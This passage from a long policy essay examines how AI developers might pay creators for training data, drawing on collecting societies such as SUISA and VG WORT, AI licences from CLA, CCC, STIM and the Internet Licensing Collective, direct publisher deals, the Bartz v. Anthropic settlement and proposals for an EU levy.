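A voluntary fund for AI training data would probably do about as badly as the Cali Fund if it asked every company that uses AI to contribute. It might do better if it asked only the largest developers, because a handful of companies can see whether the others are paying, and a government can put pressure on all of them at once. But none of them would want to pay first, and a developer could still train on the same public web pages without contributing.

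The influenza framework suggests how data contributors could use their leverage over material that developers don't yet have, such as this week's news, current forum discussions and specialist archives that nobody has put online. If the owners sold access together, under one contract with an annual fee, a developer that refused to pay would have to go without material it needed. This might work for news publishers and large platforms. It would do little for people whose old posts are already in every major dataset. They would still need a law, such as a compulsory levy.

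Conditions on access would also cause problems for everyone else. A forum that blocks AI companies usually blocks researchers and small developers too, and many Wikipedia editors would object to a fee for reading articles they gave away.

The influenza framework's fee covers part of the cost of a shared service, and a similar fee could suit wikis and public archives. Their owners could ask the developers that download the most to cover half the running costs, split according to how much each one downloads. An archive that cost $10 million a year to run would receive $5 million, and nobody would have to calculate what a particular article was worth to a model.

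## How do collecting societies share out money, and what do they keep?

The influenza pool raises money because vaccine makers need something that the WHO's network controls. French composers and publishers gained similar leverage in 1851 by founding SACEM to charge cafés and concert halls for the songs played there. Collecting societies have since spread to most of the world. Their confederation, CISAC, put worldwide collections for 2025 at about €15.5 billion (Schlinger, 2026, *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*). That is more than two thousand times what Nagoya Protocol deals bring in each year.

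The total was 11.3 per cent higher than the €13.97 billion in CISAC's *Global Collections Report 2025* (2025), which covered 228 societies in 111 countries. About half of the increase came from counting a large American body, The MLC, for the first time, so underlying growth was closer to 5 per cent. Music accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the money, and film, theatre, literature and visual art account for the rest.

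### From a song to a payment

Suppose a songwriter in Bern joins SUISA, the Swiss society for composers, lyricists and music publishers. She signs a mandate that lets SUISA license her songs, and registers each one, naming her co-writers and publisher. SUISA has contracts with about 100 sister societies, which license her songs abroad while SUISA licenses their members' songs in Switzerland. SUISA can therefore offer a radio station nearly all the world's music under one blanket licence.

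The station pays a published tariff. SUISA's annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2025*, explains that the society negotiates each tariff with the associations of music users, and that a federal arbitration commission must then approve it, so SUISA can't simply raise the price. The commission decides in a panel of five, with three neutral members and one from each side. An approved tariff binds the courts, so users can't hold out for a better price. When concert promoters demanded a much lower rate, the commission kept the old level, and the promoters lost their appeal in July 2025.

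Next, SUISA has to find out what the station played, so it matches broadcasters' reports to its register of works. In the United States, The MLC does the same with reports from streaming services. Its *February 2026 Member Newsletter* (2026) describes a monthly attempt to match newly reported recordings to a public database of songs. The February round covered about $80.2 million in royalties, mostly for music streamed in November. A misspelt title or a missing co-writer can leave a song without a match.

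The society then uses a distribution key to work out how much to pay for each use. Swiss law requires SUISA to pay in proportion to what the use of each work earned, but allows estimates where exact accounting would cost too much. For broadcasts, SUISA works out a value per second. Each play of a three-minute song on national radio earned between 1.34 and 42.49 Swiss francs in 2025. One member unsuccessfully appealed SUISA's decision to class the music in several programmes as background music.

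Shops and restaurants don't keep lists of the songs they play, so SUISA had a polling institute survey about 3,000 businesses. The survey showed that SUISA's distribution key gave too much to national broadcasts, brass bands, choirs and yodelling groups, and too little to concerts, advertisements and private stations. SUISA changed the key, but used the survey's margin of error to reduce the losses for the groups that had been overpaid.

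### Where 100 francs go

In 2025 SUISA took in 215.6 million francs from licences. Scaled down to 100 francs, it divided the money like this:

| Use | Francs |
|---|---|
| Administration | 13.0 |
| Social and cultural funds | 5.4 |
| Distribution to rightsholders | 81.6 |

SUISA advertises that about 87 of every 100 francs go to artists, but this is true only if the money it puts into social and cultural funds counts as payment to artists. Three-quarters of the money in those funds goes to a foundation that supplements older members' incomes and helps those in hardship, and the rest promotes Swiss music. SUISA makes the same deductions from money it sends abroad, although foreign songwriters are unlikely to benefit from a Swiss retirement scheme. In 2025 its deductions reduced the amount for foreign societies from 72.4 million francs to 56.9 million. A songwriter's home society may then make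 its own deduction, as SUISA does when it keeps about 4 per cent of what it receives from abroad.

Administration also costs more than 13 francs. SUISA's total expenses were 39.7 million francs, or 18.4 per cent of its licence income. It covered part of this with other income, including service fees and investment returns. At the end of the year it held 138 million francs in securities. Since it has almost no capital of its own, most of this was royalties it had collected but not yet paid out, so members also contribute to the costs by waiting for their money.

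Some of the 81.6 francs take years to reach rightsholders. SUISA allocated 159.9 million francs to rightsholders in 2025 and paid out 150.2 million, or 94 per cent. At that rate, about five of the 81.6 francs would still be unpaid. Reasons for delay include missing payment details, late usage reports and lawsuits.

When SUISA can't identify a song's owners, it sets the money aside and keeps looking for five years. After that, it can use the money to reduce running costs or top up other members' payments. In 2025 it released 6.8 million francs left over from 2019, all for top-ups. From the third quarter of 2026, most payments will rise by 5 per cent for a year, so a songwriter due 50 francs will get another 2.50 and a publisher due a million will get another 50,000. Because the top-up is a percentage of each payment, money that belonged to obscure songwriters goes mainly to the members who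 already earn the most.

The United States has the same problem on a larger scale. When The MLC began work in 2021, streaming services handed over about $424 million in royalties that they had not matched to owners. Under American law, The MLC must hold this money for a time and can then divide what remains unclaimed among publishers by market share.

### Who gets how much

More than half of SUISA's 43,149 registered authors received nothing in 2025. Payments to the other 19,663, and to 1,700 publishers, varied widely.

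| Payment in the year (francs) | Authors | Publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 8,116 | 428 |
| 100 to 499 | 5,780 | 467 |
| 500 to 999 | 2,073 | 177 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 3,219 | 411 |
| 10,000 or more | 475 | 217 |

Authors received 28.8 million francs. The 71 per cent of paid authors who got less than 500 francs together received at most 13 per cent of this. If the average payment in each lower bracket was the bracket's midpoint, the top 475 authors got about 46 per cent. Publishers received 43.5 million francs, about 50 per cent more than authors. SUISA explains that the big international publishers are its direct clients and that it manages music from all over the world for them.

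This inequality doesn't show that the key is unfair. Many registered members probably wrote one song that was rarely played, and a key based on use should pay them very little. But a society pays for popularity, which is a poor match for need or effort, so it won't support a typical creator.

Voting is unequal too. SUISA gives a vote only to those who have been registered for at least a year and have earned at least 3,000 francs from their rights, which leaves 7,967 voters among 45,984 authors and publishers. VG WORT, the German society for writers and publishers of texts, has 1,429 full members and 367,745 authors and publishers under contract, according to its *Geschäftsbericht 2025*. The others can elect delegates to the members' meeting. These limits give the highest earners the most say over the distribution key, though both societies have a reason for them, because people with little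 money at stake may not study the accounts.

### What societies cost to run

Collecting societies publish cost ratios but calculate them differently. SWISSPERFORM, which collects for Swiss performers and producers, gives two for the same year in its *Annual Report 2025*, 11.04 per cent net and 14.88 per cent gross.

GEMA's *Growth and economic stability* reports that the German music society's total expenses were 14.1 per cent of its total income, including investment income, down from 14.9 per cent in 2024. Creative Industries News' *SACEM celebrated 175th anniversary with record collections (€1.70bn) and distributions (€1.50bn)* gives a figure of 9.8 per cent for SACEM. For the Netherlands, Buma's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists €39.7 million in management costs and €244.9 million in royalties to be distributed.

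| Society | Covers | Cost | What the figure compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| VG WORT | German texts | 8.9% | Operating costs and income |
| SACEM | French music | 9.8% | Expenses and revenue |
| SWISSPERFORM | Swiss performers and producers | 11.0% or 14.9% | Net or gross expenses and income |
| SUISA | Swiss music | 13.0% | Deduction and licence income |
| GEMA | German music | 14.1% | All expenses and all income |
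| Buma | Dutch music | 16.2% | Management costs and royalties to be distributed |

These figures suggest a rough range of 9 to 16 per cent, but they are not a sound basis for ranking the societies. SACEM has an advantage because about half of its money came from abroad, where other societies had already collected it. Buma's costs rose by 35 per cent in two years, while the amount it distributed fell slightly, from €205.5 million to €200.8 million. The royalties it had available to distribute grew by 28 per cent, so some of its extra work may show up in later payments.

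A society's payout for a single year can also look generous because it includes money collected earlier. ALCS's *Annual Transparency Report 2024/2025* (2025) shows that the British writers' society paid out £47.5 million in a year when it collected £45.2 million, which required money from earlier years.

The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) charges its members nothing. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes a compulsory blanket licence, which Congress created in 2018 for streaming and downloads. Congress made the streaming services pay the running costs on top of the royalties, so those costs don't come out of songwriters' payments.

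### Failures and regulation

In Spain, some members of the society SGAE gamed its distribution key. They registered slightly altered versions of existing music as new works, and television stations played them in the small hours, often too quietly to hear. Each broadcast earned royalties, and the stations' own publishing companies took a share. Spanish police made arrests in 2017, and CISAC expelled SGAE for a year in 2019. Spain later capped the share of television royalties that night-time music could earn. SGAE's register and broadcast logs were accurate in a sense, since the stations had played the music, but the key was at fault because it paid for airtime that hardly anyone wanted.

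For decades, VG WORT gave publishers a fixed share of the money from copying levies, up to half in some categories. An author sued, and in 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that VG WORT could not pay publishers money legally owed to authors. VG WORT had to reclaim payments from publishers. Since 2021, German law has again allowed publishers a share, but at least two-thirds must go to authors.

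In a second lawsuit, filed in 2019, an academic author challenged VG WORT's payments to editors of collected volumes and its grants for scholarly publishing. Courts in Munich ruled against both the payments and the grants. In November 2024 the Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice whether societies may fund culture in this way. VG WORT has stopped paying editors and making new printing grants until the case ends, so a dispute over one distribution rule has left editors without these payments for years. VG WORT expected the EU court to answer during 2026.

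The EU had already tightened the rules in its 2014 directive on collective rights management. Italy's society, SIAE, had lost tens of millions of euros invested in Lehman Brothers, the American bank that collapsed in 2008, and other members complained of late payments and opaque accounts. Under the directive, a society must keep royalties separate from its own assets and invest them in the rightsholders' interest. It must generally pay within nine months of the end of the financial year and publish a transparency report. Its members' meeting must approve the general policy on distribution, deductions and unclaimed money. The figures above are available largely because of this directive. Switzerland is outside the EU, but its society, SUISA, also publishes a transparency report because it works in Liechtenstein, which has adopted the rules.

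The directive requires disclosure and a vote by members, but VG WORT's members could not have learned from either that the split they approved was unlawful. Members who profit from a bad split may also vote to keep it.

American regulation started from the opposite worry, that societies would charge users too much. A blanket licence puts thousands of competing songwriters under one price, which looks like price-fixing. The Justice Department sued the two main societies, ASCAP and BMI, and both accepted court decrees in 1941 that still apply in amended form. The decrees require both societies to license anyone who asks, treat similar users alike and leave songwriters free to sell licences directly. If a society and a user can't agree on a fee, a federal judge in New York sets it.

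The decrees mainly protect the businesses that pay. They did not stop BMI from becoming for-profit in 2022, or its owners from selling it to a private equity firm in 2024. Any American society for AI training would face the same antitrust problem.

### Paying people who never joined

A voluntary licence covers only the society's members, and a broadcaster can't check whether every song's rightsholders have joined. The Nordic countries solved this in the early 1960s with extended collective licences, which also cover non-members. The society must already represent enough rightsholders of the relevant kind, and it must treat non-members the same as members. Since 2019, EU law has expressly allowed any member state to adopt such licences.

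Norway's National Library uses an extended licence to put books that are still in copyright online for readers in Norway. The library pays the society Kopinor a fee per page, and authors or publishers can withdraw their books. Kopinor passes most of its domestic money to writers' and publishers' organisations, which often spend it on grants, so an individual author may never be paid for a particular book. The money handled under extended licences and the cost of running them are hard to isolate, because societies process them through the same system as members' licences.

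Germany has a similar scheme for books that are no longer on sale, but it brought VG WORT nothing in 2025. A change in copyright law had forced the society to suspend licensing under the scheme in 2021. VG WORT signed a new agreement with the government in early 2025, and the national library resumed its licensing service that summer.

Private copying levies are charged to the makers and importers of phones, printers and hard drives, because nobody can license each person who copies a film or an article at home. Societies collect the money, usually through a joint body, and divide it according to estimates of what people copy. The levies raised €1.06 billion worldwide in 2024, according to *New Private Copying Global Study highlights the continued importance of private copying*, a notice from OPI, the Greek copyright office. Each consumer paid a few euros a year.

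VG WORT received about €76 million from device levies in 2025, half of its income. GEMA received €50.6 million from the private copying levy, less than 4 per cent of its income. Music has many other paying users, while most copying of texts happens where no society could sell a licence.

Levies are cheap to collect. SUISA spent 7.2 per cent of its income from levies and similar legal claims on running them, against 23.3 per cent for concerts and other public performances. But it deducted 12.8 per cent from the levy income, so people who receive levy money help to pay for collecting from concert halls.

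Levy laws can lag behind technology. The Swiss tariff covers copies on phones and tablets but not those in cloud storage, and SUISA was still negotiating over the cloud in 2026. The EU's Court of Justice has tied these levies to the harm that private copying causes, and ruled in 2010 that countries can't charge them indiscriminately on equipment clearly meant for business use. EU governments therefore can't treat a copying levy as a general tax on electronics to benefit artists.

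**Public lending right** pays authors when libraries lend their books. Denmark introduced it in 1946. Germany's federal and state governments paid €14.08 million for library lending in 2025, of which VG WORT received €9.12 million. At VG WORT's overall cost ratio, handling that share would cost about €0.8 million. Britain pays authors a few pence per loan from a government grant of £6.6 million a year, and roughly a tenth of the grant goes on running costs. No author can receive more than £6,600 a year, which leaves more for less popular writers. A collecting society that depends on keeping its bestselling members would find it hard to adopt such a cap.

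### What made these systems work

Having few payers is the clearest advantage in keeping costs down. Switzerland's national broadcaster alone paid SUISA 32.85 million francs, 15 per cent of the society's licence income, under a single tariff. SUISA spent 8.9 per cent of its broadcasting income on running costs. The share was more than twice as high for public performance, probably because that involves choirs, churches, dance schools and thousands of restaurants. It was 61 per cent for copies on discs and other recordings, because income had shrunk to 3.7 million francs while much of the work remained.

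Collecting societies also need an enforceable right and a known price before they can collect. German law has given authors a claim against video platforms such as YouTube since 2021, but VG WORT had collected nothing from it by the end of 2025 because the parties were still in arbitration and court. Such disputes can take years. At the end of 2020, VG WORT began arbitration against the German governments over universities' use of texts in digital course materials. It reached a deal in early 2026 that covers use since 2017. If the finance ministers approve the deal, the first money will arrive in 2027.

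Counting uses matters mostly for dividing money fairly among recipients. Levies work without counts, but societies then base shares on surveys and can underpay a whole group for years, as SUISA did with concert music. Where uses are easy to count, people can manufacture them, as SGAE's members did.

A society also needs a registry that links each work to someone it can pay. Publishers and authors registered 4.7 million works with SUISA in 2025, and publishers supplied 99 per cent of them. Professional music has companies whose business is to keep these records, which is one reason it collects so much more than other fields.

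VG WORT comes closest to paying ordinary people who write online. Authors and publishers can place an invisible counter in a web page. In 2025 the system covered 38.9 million texts and counted 37.4 billion visits. Bloggers can earn money this way if they sign a contract with VG WORT, add the counter and report the text. But someone who reviews restaurants on a company's website can't add a counter to the page.

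## Can voluntary licences pay for AI training?

Collecting societies have begun to offer licences for AI, which both rightsholders and developers are free to refuse. A developer has less reason to sign one than a radio station does, because courts have let some developers train on copyrighted work without permission, and copies of most copyrighted work are already online. A society therefore has to sell something that developers can't take for themselves, such as new articles, clean files or protection from lawsuits.

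Some of the licences cover training, and some cover fine-tuning, which continues a finished model's training on narrower material such as medical journals. Others cover retrieval, in which a product looks up documents while it answers a question, or prompting, in which an employee, for example, pastes an article into a chatbot for a summary. Collecting societies for text began with prompting, which is close to the office photocopying they already licensed. Stephens points out in *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI* that the early American and Australian licences for prompting did not let anyone train a model. In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) added prompting to its workplace licences from May 2025, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use* (2025).

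### The licences on offer

CLA's training licence has taken longer. CLA first promised it for the third quarter of 2025 and later spoke of a launch in 2026. It covers training, fine-tuning and retrieval, for text only. Wiggin's *AI and Publishing* explains that publishers opt in and choose which works to offer and for which uses. The works go into a repository from which AI companies can license them. CLA would take its costs out of the fees and pass the rest to authors and publishers through their own societies. The 2025 plan also required developers to report which works they had used and how they had obtained them (National Law Review's *UK’s Collective Licensing Initiative Aims to Harmonize AI and Copyright Law* (2025)).

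In return, CLA promises to indemnify developers against infringement claims by third parties. This protection may be worth more to a cautious company than the texts, many of which it could find elsewhere. CLA's *AI Training Licensing for Businesses* gives no price and names no customers, and interested companies fill in a form.

The American counterpart is the Copyright Clearance Center (CCC). In March 2026 it announced that it would have four AI licences (CCC 2026). Two let businesses and universities use texts internally, and one charges per use, starting with summaries. Only the AI Systems Training License is for organisations that train models for outside customers. CCC's *Addressing Responsible AI with Voluntary Collective Licensing* presents it as the answer to unlicensed training. CCC does not publish the price or the names of the buyers.

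Music societies have been more open about payment terms. In September 2025 the Swedish society STIM launched a licence that lets AI companies train on its members' songs in return for a fee and a share of revenue. The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users make songs with AI. Licensees must use software that tries to trace each generated song to the works behind it, a measurement problem that other societies avoid. A year earlier, the German society GEMA had proposed a steeper price of 30 per cent of a developer's net income plus a share of what AI-made music later earns.

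European collecting societies face a legal difficulty that American ones don't, because the EU's exception for text and data mining may already allow much AI training, though its reach is unsettled. *Licensing works for AI* (Still, 2026) asks whether Nordic societies may sell licences for uses that the law already allows, given that EU rules oblige societies to negotiate responsibly. The paper treats it as clear, however, that an AI product needs permission to put protected works into its output, so societies have more to sell to a company whose chatbot prints lyrics than to one that only trains on them.

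The newest scheme does not cover training. On 12 November 2026 more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms launched the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), a nonprofit, with Yahoo's AI search engine Scout as its first customer. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the deal as payment for using publishers' content in AI answers. Yahoo pays one blanket fee for all the collective's content. The fee is a percentage of Scout's revenue that rises as revenue grows, so that start-ups can afford to join. According to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026), ILC co-founder Doug Leeds would not say how much Yahoo pays.

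ILC divides Yahoo's fee among publishers according to how much of their content Scout uses and whether it credits them. Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, quotes the example of an AI product that checks a fact against one publisher's page and displays detailed election results from the Associated Press, with credit. The Associated Press would get more than the other publisher. Yahoo pays the same fee whether or not Scout credits a publisher, so it gains nothing by leaving out the credit, but the publisher gets less.

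Yahoo is a weak test of demand because it is itself a publisher and backed the collective's licensing standard, RSL, when it launched in 2025. The Cali Fund's first donor was also a company whose head had helped to plan the fund. The collective's operating terms are also still new. Nobody working for it drew a salary before the first licence, and Leeds told the trade publication Digiday that the collective would take a cut of royalties once they arrived.

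| Licence | What it covers | Price | Named licensee |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLA (British text) | Training, fine-tuning, retrieval | On enquiry | None |
| CCC's AI Systems Training License (text) | Training for outside customers | Not public | None |
| STIM (Swedish music) | Training | A fee and a share of revenue | Songfox |
| ILC (web publishers) | Use in AI answers | A blanket fee that rises with revenue | Yahoo Scout |

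None of these schemes has a public payout figure. The consultancy Mather Economics has estimated that collective licensing could give publishers 15 to 35 per cent of AI companies' revenue, which within three years could exceed the entire American display advertising market. It based this on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and a model of how AI systems improve with more training data. The estimate reflects what data is worth to developers, not what they would agree to pay. Spotify passes on roughly two-thirds of its revenue because it would have no service without the record labels' permission, but no AI company depends on permission from websites in the same way.

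### Direct deals

Most of the money so far has come from contracts between one large developer and one large rightsholder. The Associated Press signed with OpenAI in 2023 and with Google at the start of 2025, and has since joined a marketplace that Microsoft is building for publishers, according to Digiday. News Corp's five-year deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million. Media Minute puts Microsoft's deal with Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, at about $10 million in its first year, with further payments through 2027. A more recent agreement, between Condé Nast and Meta, became public when Condé Nast's former chief executive mentioned it, as Davies (2026) reported on 30 November in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*.

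These contracts are usually confidential, so the published sums are partly guesswork. They also favour large companies. CLA's general counsel, Serena Dederding, told a UK Parliament committee that direct deals tend to be between larger developers and larger publishers, and that many creators can't yet get into the market. An industry source quoted by the Reuters Institute said OpenAI appeared to be signing one deal per country, usually with the biggest publisher. A regional newspaper then has little to offer that OpenAI hasn't already licensed from a national one.

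Many of the deals are not about training either. Rob Kelly, who had logged 99 of them by September 2026, says in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that training is becoming a smaller part of them. Sag noticed something similar a year earlier. Several well-known deals mainly buy reliable access to a publisher's feed, so a chatbot can look things up. Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts and could never sue over them, yet developers pay it for access. Google has been expanding a scheme that pays publishers by the value of their content, though *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that some critics are sceptical.

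The reason for the shift is commercial. A developer may already have a newspaper's archive, but it doesn't have the paper's future articles. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* argues that publishers have more power than their behaviour suggests, because AI systems need a continuous supply of good human work. This argument applies mainly to news.

Lawsuits also lead to deals. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI with a commercial agreement, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026), which lists many news publishers that have sued AI companies or signed deals with them. Developers sometimes pay to end a lawsuit as well as to use the articles, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the price is for each.

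Books are the exception because developers have paid a publicly known price per title to train on them. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered authors of some older non-fiction books an optional three-year training licence at $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. That $5,000 is more than 500 times the nine dollars that a novel would earn if a developer spread $1 billion evenly over its training data. Developers apparently value professionally edited books far more than their share of the training text would suggest.

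**Shutterstock's Contributor Fund** is the best-known attempt to share money from such deals among many small contributors. Shutterstock, which sells photographers' images, has supplied OpenAI with training data, and it set up the fund after announcing an expanded partnership with OpenAI in late 2022. When Shutterstock sells a dataset, the fund gives contributors a share of the revenue in proportion to the number of their images in the dataset. Contributors can opt out of future datasets.

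This is payment by volume, and the sums per picture are bound to be small. Media Minute puts Shutterstock's AI licensing revenue at over $100 million. If the fund passed on 30 per cent of $100 million, spread over a library of about 700 million images, each image would earn about four cents, and a photographer with 2,000 images would get about $86. Shutterstock can make payments this small because it already has an account for every contributor and pays them for ordinary sales.

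### Bartz v. Anthropic as a test of paying per work

The largest payment to authors came from the settlement of Bartz v. Anthropic, in which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over 482,460 books, or about $3,000 a book before fees and costs. Judge Alsup had already held that training on books was fair use, so the remaining claims were about the pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded and kept. The company agreed to destroy those files. It received no licence for future training, and authors can still sue over what its models produce.

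The price therefore reflects American penalties more than what a book contributes to a model. A court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, which for 482,460 books would have come to about $72 billion. No sensible company would risk that at trial. The price was fairly close to what HarperCollins had negotiated for a licence, but that is a coincidence.

The settlement is more instructive as an example of paying a very large number of rightsholders. Alsup had found that Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Many were duplicates, and to qualify a book also needed a standard book number and a timely registration with the U.S. Copyright Office, so the final list had fewer than half a million titles. Most countries have no such register, and authors who had published only abroad often had no registration and got nothing. The lawyers needed a list of registered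 titles, much as SUISA needs its register of songs.

Every title on the list counts the same, whether it was a bestseller or a little-known manual, and nobody tried to measure what each book had contributed. Owners had until the end of March 2026 to file a claim. For trade and university press books, author and publisher split the money equally by default, unless their contract sets a different split, and authors who hold all the rights keep all of it. Textbooks have no default split because their contracts vary too much.

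In December 2025 the authors' lawyers asked for $300 million in fees, 20 per cent of the total. If the court granted the full amount, each book would bring in about $2,490, and an author on the default split would get about $1,240. The collecting societies that publish their costs keep between 9 and 16 per cent, but they don't have to win a lawsuit first. The authors in the Anthropic case would have received nothing if their lawyers had lost. Anthropic pays in four instalments, and the last is due in September 2027, more than six years after the first downloads. Money that owners don't claim doesn't go back to the company.

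Some authors thought the sum was too low. John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, and several others left the settlement and sued Anthropic and other developers separately. Hollich lists their suit among the new cases. They could win more than $3,000 a book, but they risk getting nothing.

### Can licences scale?

The law professors Pamela Samuelson and Matthew Sag doubt that licensing could ever cover what developers use. Stephens, who disagrees with Samuelson, lists the objections she made in the *UCLA Law Review*. A licence would have to cover every kind of work at once. It would be expensive to run because there could be billions of creators, and the agencies might keep most of the money. Nobody knows how to price each use, or whether a developer should pay once or every time it trains. Start-ups would have to pay for data that older companies took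 for free, and developers in countries that required no licence would have an advantage. Samuelson also questioned collective licences in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026.

Sag argues that because any single work adds almost nothing to a model, a deal is worthwhile only with someone who controls a very large collection. The few such owners don't have enough text. The *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3. Sag concludes that nobody could train a leading model on licensed and public-domain material alone, though he says this doesn't settle whether training is fair use. He also accepts that there is a plausible case for licensing retrieval, where a product quotes or closely paraphrases particular articles.

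Stratton (2025), a former lawyer for the Association of American Publishers, argues in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers’ Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees* that the feasibility of licensing should be judged on professional work rather than the whole internet. The association has about 110 members, and a licence with one publisher could cover more than 100,000 titles. Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used, held about 190,000. Licences with fifteen news companies would cover 10 to 13 per cent of the web addresses in three datasets modelled on early language-model training data. The business publisher Dow Jones alone had signed nearly 4,000 licences with news publishers.

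Both sides' numbers can be right. If the books in Books3 averaged 100,000 words, they would make up about 0.17 per cent of Llama 3's training data, and no number of publishers' contracts would supply the rest. The fifteen news companies had a tenth of the addresses in datasets built from pages that Reddit users had linked to. That method favours news, so the companies' share of the whole web is surely smaller. Sag has shown that developers can't license everything, but they can license the text they probably value most per word, as Stratton has shown. Being unable to find the owners of other text, such as restaurant reviews, doesn't excuse a developer from paying for books.

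Price is a harder problem than the number of contracts. At the HarperCollins rate, a book of 100,000 words costs a developer nearly four cents a token to license. Licensing all 15 trillion tokens at that rate would cost a single company more than $500 billion, so the prices in today's deals could not extend to the whole web. Either professional work will keep a separate, higher price while ordinary writing earns almost nothing, or the price of licensing books will fall as developers license more of them.

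Stratton also argues that American fair use law gives developers a reason not to create a market for training licences. One of the four fair use factors is the effect on the market for the work, and a working licence market makes unlicensed training harder to defend. He notes that some developers now call their contracts "access" agreements, perhaps for this reason. If he is right, the small number of training licences is partly the result of a legal tactic, and is weaker evidence about whether licences are practical than it seems. His own side has the opposite incentive, since every deal that publishers announce helps them in court.

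Huss-Ekerhult and Baris (2025) argue in *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI* that collective management has repeatedly made licensing work where individual contracts could not, and that AI needs no new type of organisation. Both work for the international federation of societies that license the copying of text and images, which has more than 160 members in about 90 countries. People once made the same complaint about photocopying that they now make about AI, that nobody could ask every author for permission. In 1973 a Swedish society signed a licence with the education ministry for copying in schools, and other countries followed.

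The comparison with school copying licences holds for the paperwork, but not for how much each side needs the other. The Swedish government agreed to pay, and a school that copies a chapter for thirty pupils knows which chapter it copied. The law also helps in Britain, Jamaica, Kenya and Hong Kong, where some exceptions that let schools copy for free may not apply when a suitable licence is available. A similar rule for AI would make a collecting society's licence much more valuable as soon as it went on sale, because a developer could no longer refuse the licence and still rely on the exception. The licence would remain voluntary in name, but the developer would have far less choice about buying it.

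Stephens, who expects licensing to prevail, concedes that buying licences from the societies is not yet easy. A music user deals with a handful of them, but an AI developer wants music, pictures, books and news together, and Canada alone has 36 collectives. He expects developers to sign with whoever has the broadest coverage and ignore the others. Trade bodies are trying to simplify licensing. The News/Media Alliance, which represents American publishers, has negotiated joint deals with two small AI companies, Bria and ProRata. Bria's deal pays publishers according to how often its answers draw on their articles. The alliance's head told Digiday that a single template saves both sides many meetings.

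Spain proposed a decree that would have let collecting societies license AI uses for non-members too. It withdrew the plan after rightsholders, whom the decree was supposed to pay, complained that it would limit their options. They probably objected because those with valuable catalogues expected to get better terms on their own. A collective licence has to include these rightsholders to attract developers, but they have the least need for one.

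### Who keeps the fee

A licence pays whoever holds the rights. Elena Izyumenko, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, argued in October 2026 that politicians defend payment for AI training as a human right of creators while the money goes to publishers, labels and studios. The European Parliament had used that language in a March resolution. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that she relies on the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, which protects people's interests in works they authored. A record label that bought a song isn't its author, and stronger copyright may help the label without raising the songwriter's pay.

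Her argument is legal and doesn't measure payments, but the available evidence is consistent with it. Jia and colleagues found that public data deals rarely mention sharing revenue with the people who produced the data. According to Boston College's *Copyright, Author's Rights, and Generative AI*, some academic publishers licensed their authors' work to AI developers without consulting them, while others asked each author to opt in. Academic authors are badly placed to object because many have signed away their copyright and journals mostly pay them nothing.

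Most of the exceptions on the public record are cases where a contract, a law or a court required publishers to share more. HarperCollins needed its authors' agreement, so it offered them half. The French newspaper *Le Monde* gives its journalists a quarter of what it earns from AI deals, and French law entitles them to a share of what platforms pay for press content. In the Anthropic settlement, the claims process set the default split, and a judge had to approve the terms.

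Collecting societies are better than direct deals in this respect, because authors sit on their boards and distribution rules set the shares in advance. Under the British scheme, authors would be paid through their own society. But publishers choose which works to include, and may do so without giving the author a say. An author whose publisher stays out earns nothing from the scheme. Societies don't guarantee authors the larger share either, as SUISA's payments to publishers show.

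*Copyright and AI in the UK* proposes solving this with a right to "equitable remuneration". Publishers and producers would still negotiate with AI companies, but the law would entitle authors, artists and performers to part of the proceeds. The right resembles the Belgian rule for streaming, and it would not change the number of negotiations, since the publisher or producer already has a contract with the creator. It would benefit novelists whose publishers have signed with a developer, but novelists whose publishers have no deal would get nothing, nor would people whose work never had a publisher.

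## Would a compulsory levy reach the people whom licences miss?

A compulsory levy, unlike a right to equitable remuneration, could pay creators whose publishers have no deal with an AI company. The law would let developers train on published work without asking permission, but would make them pay into a fund for creators. Many European countries already have a similar arrangement for home copying.

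The Dutch language model GPT-NL illustrates why supporters want a compulsory levy. Its developers use only licensed material, and Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* argues that they have in effect created a levy by contract. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and the large commercial developers, whose revenue would make such a system worth running, would not join voluntarily.

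### Charging for sales instead of training

*Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a discussion paper from the European think tank Open Future, sets out how an EU levy could work. A company would owe money once it sold access in the EU to an AI model trained on publicly available content, wherever the company was based or had trained the model. An American developer that trained a chatbot in Texas would pay a percentage of what it earned from European customers, whereas a charge on training inside the EU would not apply to it. Researchers would pay nothing, and neither would a developer that released a model under an open-source licence, until somebody sold access to that model.

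In return, developers could ignore the opt-outs that EU law now lets rightsholders declare. Creators could keep their work out of training data only by putting it behind a paywall or some other barrier, and could then license it. Retrieval deals, such as Yahoo's, would continue.

The money would go into a single EU fund. Collecting societies would distribute the larger part to creators and rightsholders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. Creators could not waive this claim, so a publisher could not make a waiver a condition of a book contract. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters.

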